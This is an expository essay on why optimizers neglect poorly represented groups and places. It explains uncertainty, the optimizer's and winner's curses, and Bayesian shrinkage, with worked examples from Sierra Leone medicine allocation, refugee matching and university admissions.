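# Why optimizers neglect the parts of the world their models represent poorly

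## How a model can represent part of the world poorly

An optimizer is any procedure, person or program that searches a set of options and takes the one its model scores highest. It needs a model because the true value of an option is usually unknown when it has to choose. A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, and a ministry cannot know how many children a shipment of vaccine will protect, so both rely on predictions learned from past data. These predictions are rarely equally good everywhere, because some people, places and outcomes have left long records and others have left few or none. The optimizer's choices change what each of them receives, and those its model represents poorly lose out in some settings and gain in others.

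Suppose a national health agency has a fixed budget to divide among ten districts. Its analysts use past clinic records to fit a formula that estimates, for each district, how many serious illnesses an extra $10,000 would prevent. A computer program then sends money to the districts with the highest estimates until the budget runs out. Nine districts have years of monthly reports. The tenth is remote, its clinics are short of staff, and only a handful of its reports arrived.

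The analysts' formula is a predictive model, which is a function learned from data that estimates the outcome of an action or the quality of an option. The program that allocates the money is the optimizer, and its objective is the number it maximizes, total predicted illnesses prevented. The agency presumably also cares about pain and waiting times, which that number leaves out, so the objective is only a proxy for what the agency wants. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally for outputs or plans that score high on an explicit objective. It gives a bottle cap as a counterexample, because the cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything. The budget program is an optimizer in this sense. A committee that ranks districts from a spreadsheet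 is one more loosely, and it makes little difference to the remote district which of the two does the ranking.

Something close to this arrangement exists in Sierra Leone. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, describe a system that helps the country's National Medical Supplies Agency distribute free medicines for pregnant women and children under five. Each quarter a model forecasts the demand for each product at each health facility. An optimization program then divides the central stock of each product so as to minimize expected unmet demand, the number of units that facilities need and do not get:

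minimize E[ Σₙ max(Dₙ − aₙ − sₙ, 0) ], subject to Σₙ aₙ ≤ b and every aₙ ≥ 0

Here Dₙ is the uncertain demand at facility n, sₙ the stock it already has, aₙ the amount sent and b the total available. Systematic digital reporting from all facilities began only in 2020, so for the first allocation the forecasting model had at most 37 monthly figures for any product at any facility. Reports are also missing more often in poorer regions, where staff are scarce.

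The choice of objective can matter as much as the forecasts. Chung and colleagues point out that a program that minimized the number of facilities running out, rather than the number of units they were short, could score well by sending nothing to a few of the busiest facilities and keeping all the others full.

Coverage is how well the data include the situations and actions that a decision rule would lead to. Having many records does not guarantee good coverage. If a district has only ever received small grants, ten years of its monthly reports could still cover a large grant poorly. Neglect means that a part of the world gets fewer resources, less protection or less study than its true value warrants. A small allocation to a district with few patients is not neglect. Neglect can be hard to detect from records. In Sierra Leone, the records show when a patient receives a medicine but not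 when a facility that has run out turns a patient away.

### Error and uncertainty

The estimate for any district can miss the truth in two ways, and one can write it as

estimate = true benefit + systematic error + random error

Random error is the part of a model's error that would differ if chance had produced another set of records. For example, a clerk may have mistyped a figure, or the only surviving report may come from the month of an outbreak. Random error averages to zero over many sets of records. Systematic error, or bias, is the part that remains after averaging. If clinics with empty shelves record no dispensing, the records understate demand every time, and ten times as many records of the same kind would understate it just as much.

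Writers on machine learning usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more observation could reduce it. Irreducible uncertainty, also called aleatoric, is the chance variation that would remain even for somebody who knew the true probabilities. The analysts could in principle learn the remote district's average malaria rate, but no number of past reports would let them predict which villager will fall ill next March.

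How much uncertainty counts as irreducible, or aleatoric, depends on the model. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the uncertainty of classifiers, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce this part. But the extra feature can also increase epistemic uncertainty, which *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates with two overlapping groups of data points. Adding a second variable separates the groups, so aleatoric uncertainty falls, but the same number of points is now spread over a larger space with more of it empty, so epistemic uncertainty rises. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that what is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

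### Omission, noise and false extrapolation

A part of the world is poorly represented if the model or the objective omits it, the model estimates it with large random error, or the model predicts it wrongly because data about it are scarce. All three problems could affect the remote district, but only some of them would be apparent from the model's own output.

A model can omit a factor entirely. Suppose the district's worst problem is snakebite, and the clinics' report form has no box for it. The model could then predict malaria and pneumonia there perfectly and still miss most of what money could do. The margins of error on those predictions would not reveal the gap, and more reports on the same form would not close it. An omitted factor affects the model's errors only if it influences something the model does predict. If floods keep patients from the clinics in some months, and the model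 has no variable for the state of the roads, attendance will seem to vary at random and the model will treat the variation as irreducible noise, although road data would remove much of it. The uncertainty then appears in the output, but labelling it irreducible discourages anybody from looking further. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty does not cover omitted variables. As *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the vocabulary of physicists and machine-learning researchers, observes, machine-learning researchers usually mean uncertainty about the parameters of a trained model, and a variable that the model lacks has no parameter to be uncertain about. If the objective also omits an attribute, an optimizer can strip resources from that attribute without lowering its own score.

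Noise is a milder defect. The model has the right variables but too few records to estimate their values precisely. The estimate for the remote district is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over all the sets of records that chance might have produced, but any single estimate may be far off. A model can represent this defect better than the others, because standard statistical formulas give a small sample a wide margin of error, which further reports would narrow.

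Even so, the margin of uncertainty is often lost or too small. A system that passes only its best guess to the optimizer discards the margin. The margin also has to be estimated from the data, which is difficult where data are few. The Sierra Leone system, for instance, estimates the spread of demand for a product at a facility from that facility's own history with the product. If that history consisted of three or four months that happened to agree, the estimated spread would be small even if demand actually varied widely. For neural networks, one popular method trains several networks on the same records from different random starting points and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that this captures the effect of the starting points but not the effect of having drawn one set of records instead of another. For a district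 with six reports, the omitted effect probably accounts for most of the epistemic uncertainty.

False extrapolation occurs when the model fills the gap with a pattern from elsewhere that does not hold there. Extrapolation is often sensible. In Sierra Leone, one model covers all facilities for a given type of product, and Chung and colleagues give the hypothetical example of antimalarial drugs. If demand rises in the rainy season at well-documented rural clinics, the model can forecast the same rise at rural clinics with few records. But the remote district may lie at an altitude where malaria peaks later, or its people may cross a border for treatment. The forecast is then wrong in the same direction every year, and more records from the other nine districts make it more precise but no more accurate. Manheim (2018) explains in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and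 Artificial Intelligence* that learned models are approximations, and are more likely to differ markedly from reality in regions far from their training data.

A model seldom detects this kind of error. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty reflects how much its predictions vary, and predictions that share a false assumption agree with one another. Jiménez and colleagues argue that no refinement of these methods can fully fix this, because measuring bias requires access to the truth. They add that bias makes the estimate of irreducible uncertainty too high and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty too low, because the model's consistent errors are mistaken for noise in the world. They advise reading an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge.

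*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes part of this. It agrees that the spread of a calibrated model cannot encode bias, but argues that one can still trust the model's uncertainty locally if the model is calibrated. Roughly, this means that among cases with the same prediction, the true values vary about as much as the model predicts. The two papers disagree partly because they define bias differently. Either way, the reply helps little with the remote district, because checking calibration there requires outcomes from there, which the agency lacks. Other methods flag inputs that lie far from the training data. These might mark the district as unfamiliar if what makes it unusual shows up in a variable that the model has.

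### From estimates to decisions

How the agency treats a doubtful estimate depends partly on what it believed beforehand. A prior is a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about a quantity before seeing the data, and a posterior is the distribution that results from combining the prior with the data. The posterior stays near the prior when there are few reports and follows the reports more closely as they accumulate. Shrinkage means moving a noisy estimate toward the prior mean, and the noisier the estimate, the further it moves.

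The Sierra Leone system bases its prior on population. It uses satellite images, travel times and population maps to estimate how many people live within a facility's catchment, then multiplies by the share who are women and children and by the average demand per person in that group. This estimate ignores seasons, so it is noisier than the main model, but it does not depend on whether a clinic filed its reports. The system adds these estimates to its training data as artificial observations, which pull the forecasts for poorly documented facilities toward the population estimate. This adds some noise to the forecasts but reduces their bias.

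A prior can be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) stress in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that an action can be optimal under someone's beliefs and still turn out badly, because those beliefs may not match reality.

The agency also needs a rule for ranking its options based on its beliefs. The standard rule scores each option by its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) starts from this rule for an agent that chooses a sequence of actions. Pessimism instead scores each option by a low but plausible value, commonly its estimated value minus a penalty that grows with epistemic uncertainty. Minimax is stricter and picks the action whose worst case is least bad.

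### Why noise alone does not decide who loses

Suppose $10,000 would actually prevent 100 illnesses in either the remote district or a well-documented neighbour, but the agency can fund only one. Its estimate for the neighbour is 100, while random error makes its estimate for the remote district either 130 or 70, with equal probability. If the agency ranks the districts by these estimates, it funds the remote district half the time, as it would by tossing a coin. If it first subtracts 40 from the remote district's estimate as a penalty for uncertainty, the district scores 90 or 30 and is never funded, even though the need and the random error are the same.

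Ranking by raw estimates has its own drawback. Whenever the remote district wins, its estimate is 130 but its true figure is 100. This is a small instance of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than its estimate. Winning half the time is also not fair treatment once the districts differ. With the same error of 30 either way, the remote district would still win half the time if its true figure were 80, and would still lose half the time if it were 120. So poor representation does not by itself imply neglect. False extrapolation has no fixed direction either, since applying a pattern from other districts can make the remote district's estimate too high as easily as too low.

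The effect of a noisy estimate also depends on how scarce the resource is. If there is money for every district, the ranking is irrelevant. If there is money for only one district in ten, a district needs an unusually high score to be funded, while if there is money for nine in ten, only an unusually low score rules a district out. Noisy estimates are more likely to produce both kinds of score. In Sierra Leone the available stock is often about as large as the total shortfall, so a unit sent to the wrong place leaves a shortage somewhere else. If stock fell far below need, nearly every allocation that avoided waste would leave about the same total unmet demand, so the objective's value would barely differ between an allocation that spread the shortage and one that put most of it on the remote facilities.

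The effect of these errors also depends on whether anything corrects them afterwards. The Sierra Leone model is retrained each quarter on new consumption records. In the imagined agency, a remote district that gets funding because its estimate is too high will soon produce reports that bring the estimate down. But if a remote district is denied funding because its estimate is too low, it may produce no new reports, so next year's model will start from the same few records.

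## Why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

The remote district's estimate was unbiased, yet whenever the agency funded the district on the strength of it, the result fell short by 30.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option generally disappoints when someone takes a set of unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest. They suggested that this may help explain why executives are sceptical of the analyses they receive. Bidders at auctions face a related problem, the winner's curse, in which whoever bids most for an oil field has probably overestimated its value the most. Statisticians now often use "winner's curse" for both.

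### From unbiased estimates to an inflated winner

Call the true values of n options μ₁, …, μₙ and their estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. Each estimate is unbiased, so E[Vᵢ] = μᵢ. The optimizer chooses the option with the highest V. The chosen option's estimate is never below the estimate of the truly best option, because otherwise the optimizer would have chosen that one. And the chosen option's true value is never above the best true value. Taking averages gives

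E[V_chosen] ≥ E[V_best] = μ_best ≥ E[μ_chosen]

The expected disappointment, E[V_chosen − μ_chosen], is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever errors can change which option ranks first. Errors that all the options share don't contribute, because they can't change the ranking.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, split the disappointment into two parts:

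V_chosen − μ_chosen = (V_chosen − μ_best) + (μ_best − μ_chosen)

The term μ_best − μ_chosen is the regret, the value lost by picking the wrong option. The rest of the disappointment is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds μ_best, the value of the best option. The disappointment can therefore be large even when the optimizer picks the best option.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, and its average is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The chosen option therefore falls short of its estimate by about 0.85 on average, even though regret is zero because the options are identical.

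The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, though slowly. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) cites a figure of about 2 standard deviations for 30 options, and the same calculation gives about 3.2 for a thousand. A wider search therefore inflates the winning estimate more, even if the individual estimates are just as accurate.

The disappointment is smaller when the options truly differ in value, because noise is then less likely to change which one has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and increased the gap between them. The figures they first published for this were wrong because of an error in the simulation. Their correction (Smith and Winkler 2007) gives new figures, some of which appear here.

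| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment, as published in 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

All figures except the probabilities are in standard deviations of the noise. The curse persists even when the options differ by as much as the noise. At a gap of 1.0, the optimizer finds the best option nearly three times in four, but its estimate is still too high by more than half a standard deviation.

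If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the only harm is that people expect too much from it. A ministry that budgets for 130 prevented illnesses and gets 100 will have to prevent the other 30 some other way. But when some estimates are noisier than others, the highest estimate can belong to a worse option. An option that would prevent 100 illnesses but is estimated at 130 will beat one that would prevent 110 and is estimated almost exactly.

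### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that a paper the blogger co-wrote took a similar Bayesian approach a year after Smith and Winkler and attracted almost no attention.

Suppose the true values vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the estimate for option i has an error with standard deviation σᵢ, both normally distributed. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μᵢ after seeing Vᵢ is proportional to

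exp[ −(Vᵢ − μᵢ)²/2σᵢ² − (μᵢ − m)²/2τ² ]

The exponent is quadratic in μᵢ, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (Vᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ² = (μᵢ − m)/τ², and solving for μᵢ gives the shrinkage formula:

posterior mean = m + [τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²)] × (Vᵢ − m)

The fraction in brackets is the share of the estimate's distance from m that the formula keeps. It is 1 for an exact estimate, one half when the noise is as large as the real variation between options, and close to 0 for a very noisy estimate.

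Suppose $10,000 prevents 100 illnesses in a typical district, with a standard deviation of 20 between districts. The estimate is 110 for a well-documented neighbouring district, with an error of 5, and 130 for a remote district, with an error of 40. Shrinkage preserves 400/425, or 94%, of the neighbour's lead over the typical district, which lowers its estimate to 109.4. It preserves only 400/2,000, or 20%, of the remote district's lead, which lowers that estimate to 106. The money therefore goes to the neighbour, even though the remote district has the higher raw estimate.

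Shrinkage also raises low estimates, whereas a penalty for uncertainty can only lower them. A remote district's estimate of 70 would rise to 94. If every district had the same error, shrinkage would move all the estimates by the same proportion, which would change the predicted benefits but not the ranking.

Using posterior means removes the average disappointment because they already account for the data that determine the choice. A raw estimate is unbiased for a fixed true value when averaged over all the data that might have turned up. The optimizer uses the data to choose, so the raw estimate for the chosen option is no longer unbiased. A posterior mean is the average of the true value given the data that did turn up, and this holds for every option at once. Since the choice depends only on the data, knowing the data also fixes which option is chosen, and that option's expected true value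 is its posterior mean. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes below Muehlhauser's post. Single decisions can still disappoint, but over many of them the good and bad surprises cancel.

The adjusted figures don't have the same problem, as long as the prior and the error sizes are right. Another reader of the post objected that they should, because they are also estimates.

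### Where the prior comes from

That condition is demanding. If the standard deviation between districts is 40 instead of 20, the neighbour's posterior mean barely changes, at 109.8, but the remote district's rises to 115 and it ranks first again. The choice flips at a standard deviation of about 28. An analyst could easily defend either 20 or 40, so critics of the repair have a point when they say it replaces the problem of judging options with that of choosing a prior.

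One reply is that taking estimates at face value involves a prior too. The formula leaves an estimate unchanged only if τ is infinitely large compared with the noise. That amounts to thinking that $10,000 could as plausibly prevent a million illnesses as a hundred, which nobody at the agency believes. This convinces me that the estimates should be shrunk, but it doesn't show by how much.

A more practical reply is to estimate the prior from a collection of similar estimates, a method called empirical Bayes. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made up a good test. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and the label on one of them correctly reads 50. For the other nine, the commenter added the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die to the true number of coins, which gave labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best. But the variance of those nine labels is about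 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so hardly any of the variation can come from the coins. If τ², the variance of the true numbers of coins, is estimated as the difference of 5, the estimate for the box marked 60 keeps only 7% of its distance from the group's average of 48.6. It shrinks to 49.4, just below the 50 coins known to be in the correctly labeled box. All nine boxes held 45 coins. The labels contained enough information to avoid the mistake, although the margin was small and nine labels are few for estimating a prior.

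In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested this on real decisions at Meta. Companies like Meta run thousands of A/B tests, experiments that randomly show users different versions of a product, and launch the versions that do well. The team compared the original estimates from 167 experiments with estimates from Meta's later repeats on new samples. The average absolute error of the raw estimates was 1.280 thousandths. Shrinking them with the standard formula, using a prior centred on no effect and a spread learned from past experiments, reduced the error to 1.121. A hybrid version, which shrinks larger observed effects less, reduced it to 1.012.

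Their simulations also show that a bad prior could make the standard formula do worse than no correction. This happened when a few true effects were far more extreme than a normal prior allows, because the formula treated real successes as luck. The hybrid did better than both the formula and the raw estimates in those tests. Mudd and colleagues point out that even with a good prior, a company that tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the runs that passed needs to model that selection explicitly.

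Meta has many past experiments that resemble the next one, whereas the health agency has nine districts and worries about the tenth because that district may differ from them.

### Corrections that do without a prior

Experimenters can also correct the winner's estimate without a prior. The simplest way is to pick the winner with one half of the data and estimate its value with the other half. This assumes that the halves are independent and that the experimenter has data to spare. Cross-fitting repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two results, which makes up for some of the lost data.

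The bootstrap resamples the data many times to see how far the winning estimate tends to overshoot. The ordinary version fails when the top options are nearly tied, and the corrected versions require the user to choose settings. Conditional inference calculates the distribution of the winning estimate given that it won. It assumes roughly normal errors, and its margins of error can become infinitely wide near a tie.

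Which of these methods to use depends on the experimenter's goal. In simulated two-way tests, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting was best at removing the winner's bias when the versions were equal or fairly similar, while raw averages did best when the versions differed a lot. Raw averages were best for picking the better version in all the simulations, because they use all the data.

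This assumes that each option's estimate is unbiased to begin with. The assumption is reasonable in an A/B test, where everyone in a group gets the same version and the estimate is the group's average. It is much less safe when a model predicts how each person would fare under each option, including options that people like them have rarely received.

### Errors that survive a second sample

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined how researchers evaluate decision rules built on such models. They found 875 candidate papers in ten years of *Management Science*, used a language model to narrow these to 111 by title and abstract, and read those in full. In 55 of them, researchers had estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. All but two of the 55 measured the improvement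 with a model's predictions of what would have happened, and 35 used the same model to choose the decisions and to evaluate them.

Many of the papers didn't defend this. Where researchers did, Bastani and colleagues group the defences into four:

- The model is accurate on new data, stable when retrained and well calibrated.
- The historical data come from random assignment.
- The family of models is rich enough to include the truth.
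- One sample trains the model that chooses, and a separate sample trains the model that evaluates.

An optimizer can still exploit a model's errors when the predictions are unbiased and the evaluating model has errors of its own, because a model that is accurate on average can be inaccurate on the options the optimizer picks. The reported value of a decision rule equals its true value plus the model's average error on the choices the rule makes. A second sample removes the part of that error due to chance, but not any systematic error that both models share, and the optimizer favors options where that shared error is positive.

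Misspecification, meaning that no model in the family matches reality, is enough to cause this disappointment. In a version of their example, a drug's benefit rises in proportion to the dose up to 95% of the maximum, then falls steeply to zero at the maximum. Researchers give random doses to an unlimited number of patients, measure the benefit without noise and fit a straight line through the origin. The line is close to the truth at almost every dose, but it is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts 97.5% of the best achievable benefit and the real benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because a second sample would produce the same line.

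A richer model avoids that problem but has another, because it needs regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that stops it from fitting noise. Suppose refugees can go to location A or B, and their job prospects depend on a personal characteristic x, not on the location. The true effect of x is b. The model has one coefficient for the effect of x at both locations and another for any extra effect at B. In the past nearly everyone went to B, so the data show the sum of the two coefficients but very little about how to divide it. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients, sets each to b/2 because an equal split gives the smallest sum of squares.

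The model then predicts bx at B and only bx/2 at A. A looks better for people with poor prospects (negative x), so the optimizer sends them there. The estimated average gain is about 0.2b per refugee, but the true gain is zero. All of the false gain comes from the location with the fewest records, and all four defences hold. A second sample from the same history would split the effect in the same way. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the error would disappear with enough refugees at A.

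This result is compatible with Smith and Winkler's, even though ridge regression is itself a form of shrinkage and its answer is the posterior mean under a normal prior centred on zero. If the whole effect had belonged to B, the same model would have made A look worse than it was. These errors would cancel over many problems drawn from the prior, but the example fixes the truth at a point where they don't. This is another case of the objection about untrustworthy priors, and ordinary accuracy checks would miss the problem.

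### Refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues tested whether this matters at a realistic scale by simulating a problem that resettlement agencies face. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues had proposed assigning refugees in the United States to the places where a model predicted they would find work, and reported large gains in employment. The simulation copied the published mix of refugees and the share sent to each of 43 locations. A refugee's chance of getting a job was the average of a personal score and a location score. With every location full, swapping two refugees could change who got a job but not the expected number of jobs, so no assignment was better than any other.

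Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used an optimizer to place 1,000 more, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. With gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model used in the 2018 study, the evaluation showed a false gain in employment of around 60%. Published estimates for refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains, though the team warns that the ranking of the models changes under other settings. Evaluating with models retrained on resampled data, as another group had done, reduced the bias for some models but left it unchanged for one.

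Bastani and colleagues also tried inverse probability weighting, which doesn't rely on predictions. It uses only the refugees who went where the optimizer would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. Its estimates were right on average but very noisy, because with 43 locations few placements match the optimizer's. They think this is typical of problems with a medium amount of data, where there is enough to train a convincing model but too little to check what the optimizer does with it.

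The simulation shows that the method can report a large gain when there is none, though Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the gain in the real data was false. They sent their criticism to the refugee researchers before publishing it, and Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded with new estimates from the real records in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The new estimates use inverse probability weighting and an augmented version of it, which starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with observed outcomes. The table gives some of the results as percentage-point gains over actual employment rates of about 34%, with 95% confidence intervals.

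| Data | Model's own estimate | Inverse probability weighting | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 study, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2016 arrivals, newer model | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| 2016 arrivals, newer model, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

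Across all the analyses, the corrected estimates run from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and most of the intervals exclude zero. The model's figures are not consistently higher than the corrected ones. These results are decent evidence that matching would have helped, but weaker evidence of how much. Many of the intervals also include a gain of two or three points, and if the gain were that small, most of the original 13.2 points would have been due to the winner's curse. The analyses also reuse much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker support than it might seem.

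Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization may have helped them. If some refugees really do better in some places, a model that flattens those differences can still find good matches while understating how good they are. In the simulation no such differences existed, so any that the model found were false. Whether a regularized model overestimates or underestimates how good its matches are therefore depends on whether these differences exist, and the records are too sparse to establish that.

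Even if the average gain is real, some groups of arrivals may not benefit. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that for some pools of refugees, matching by predicted employment could do worse than the placement policy it replaced.

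## How unequal noise moves resources between groups

When an optimizer's estimates are noisier for one group of people than for another, it can shift places, loans or money from one group to the other, even if the estimates are right on average for both and neither group is better. As with the remote district, which group gains depends on how the optimizer ranks its options.

Suppose a university has two equally large groups of applicants, A and B. True quality, meaning how well an applicant would do on the course, follows the same normal distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The university sees only an unbiased estimate of this quality, based on school records. It knows A's schools well, so the random error in its estimates for applicants from A has a standard deviation of 0.5. It has seldom admitted anyone from B's schools, so the error for applicants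 from B has a standard deviation of 2. The university has places for 10% of all applicants.

### Four ways to fill the places

The simplest rule takes the estimates at face value and admits the highest. An estimate is true quality plus an independent error, so the variances add, and the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118 in A and √(1 + 4) = 2.236 in B. The cutoff t must let through a tenth of all applicants:

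½ P(Z > t/1.118) + ½ P(Z > t/2.236) = 0.10

Here Z is a standard normal variable. The solution is t = 2.12, which is 1.90 standard deviations above the mean of A's estimates but only 0.95 above the mean of B's. The university therefore admits 2.9% of A and 17.1% of B.

Most of the applicants admitted from B got in because noise raised their estimates. Those estimates average 3.32, but four fifths of the variance in B's estimates is noise, so the applicants' true quality averages only a fifth of that, or 0.66. The few applicants admitted from A have an average true quality of 2.04. Since B fills 86% of the places, the average true quality of the whole intake is 0.86.

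A university that knows how noisy its estimates are can rank applicants by posterior mean instead. By the shrinkage formula, the posterior mean is 0.8 times the estimate in A and 0.2 times the estimate in B. Filling the places now requires a cutoff of 0.85, which corresponds to an estimate of 1.06 in A and 4.25 in B. The two groups' admission rates swap, to 17.1% of A and 2.9% of B, and mean quality rises to 1.28. The rates swap because B's estimates are spread twice as widely as A's, but its posterior means are spread half as widely (0.45 against 0.89). The swap is exact for any two equally large groups with the same true distribution, because the standard deviation of the posterior means is the variance of true quality divided by the standard deviation of the estimates.

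A cautious university might also subtract a penalty for the uncertainty that remains after it sees the estimate. The posterior standard deviation is √(σ²/(1 + σ²)), where σ is the standard deviation of the error, which gives 0.45 in A and 0.89 in B. If the university ranks applicants by posterior mean minus one posterior standard deviation, it admits 19.7% of A and 0.3% of B. An applicant from B is then about an eighth as likely to be admitted as under ranking by posterior mean alone, but the mean quality of the intake hardly changes, at 1.26. A university that monitored only average quality would barely notice that it had almost stopped admitting people from B.

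Finally, the university could admit the top 10% of each group. The students admitted from A would then average 1.57 and those from B 0.78, for an overall mean of 1.18.

| Rule | Estimate needed in A | Estimate needed in B | Share of A admitted | Share of B admitted | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates at face value | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.9% | 17.1% | 0.86 |
| Posterior means | 1.06 | 4.25 | 17.1% | 2.9% | 1.28 |
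| Posterior mean minus one posterior standard deviation | 0.95 | 6.05 | 19.7% | 0.3% | 1.26 |
| Equal rates | 1.43 | 2.87 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.18 |

With perfect knowledge of everyone's quality, the mean would be 1.75.

If the university had places for 90% of applicants, the pattern would reverse. Taking estimates at face value would reject 17% of B and 3% of A. Ranking by posterior means would reject 17% of A and 3% of B, because the university would seldom have strong enough evidence that an applicant from B was among the worst. With places for half of applicants, both rules would admit half of each group, while the uncertainty penalty would still favour A, admitting 63% of A and 37% of B.

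### Why equal rates can raise quality

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves general versions of these results. The paper calls the difference in noise "implicit variance" because decision makers are often unaware of it. In its model, many candidates compete, true quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, and estimates are unbiased but noisier for one group. A decision maker who takes the estimates at face value underrepresents the less noisy group when selecting fewer than half of the candidates, and the noisier group when selecting more than half. Selecting by posterior means reverses both results. All of this holds whether the noisier group is a minority or a majority.

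Their main theorem is that selecting the same share of each group gives a higher mean quality than taking estimates at face value, unless the decision maker selects exactly half of all candidates, in which case the two rules coincide. The proof fixes the total number of places and treats mean quality as a function of the share of one group that gets in. This function has a single peak, at the share admitted when candidates are ranked by posterior mean. Equal rates lie between the face-value share and the peak, so moving from face value to equal rates raises mean quality. In the university example, the share of A admitted is 2.9% at face value, 10% at equal rates and 17.1% at the peak.

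A weaker quota would narrow the gap in admission rates without closing it. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employers, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. If the university applied this rule to the face-value ranking, it would admit 8.9% of A and 11.1% of B, and the mean quality of admitted students would be 1.14.

None of this applies to a Bayesian chooser, who ranks by posterior means and so already maximizes expected quality. Any quota that changes that chooser's decisions must lower expected quality, and equal admission rates would lower it from 1.28 to 1.18. The same quota takes places from B if the university previously took its estimates at face value, but gives places to B if it previously shrank them.

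The theorem also assumes that the two groups are equally good. Emelianov and colleagues tested this with 384,977 results from an Indian university entrance exam, in which more men than women had very high scores. They treated the scores as true quality and added artificial noise, with more for women. Equal rates improved the quality of a small intake by up to about 30% when the noise was much greater for women, but reduced it by around 2% when the noise was similar for both sexes. A second round of selection weakens the theorem too. If an employer shortlists candidates using noisy estimates and then learns their true quality at interview, equal rates on the shortlist help when it has barely more places than there are jobs or includes more than half the candidates. At lengths in between, they can do slight harm, of at most 2% in the simulations.

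### Statistical discrimination and effort

Economists knew the Bayesian half of this long before machine learning. Edmund Phelps used it to explain racial inequality in wages. It became part of the theory of statistical discrimination, in which an employer with imperfect information about individuals judges them partly by their group. In Phelps's model, employers pay each worker a wage equal to the worker's expected quality given a test result, and the test is less precise for one group.

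Shrinkage affects wages and places differently, though. If both groups have the same average quality, shrinkage leaves their average wages equal, because it underpays the good workers in the noisier group and overpays the weak ones by the same total. But when only the top 10% get a place, the weak candidates' slightly better scores still earn them nothing, while some good candidates miss out, so the group as a whole loses places.

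So far, we have treated quality as fixed, but people can change theirs in response to how a chooser judges them. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) describes Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz's extension of Phelps's model, in which workers decide how much effort to put into improving themselves. An employer who discounts a group's test results also discounts any improvement in them, so workers in the noisier group make less effort and earn less on average. If the employer is barred from using group membership, both groups make the same effort.

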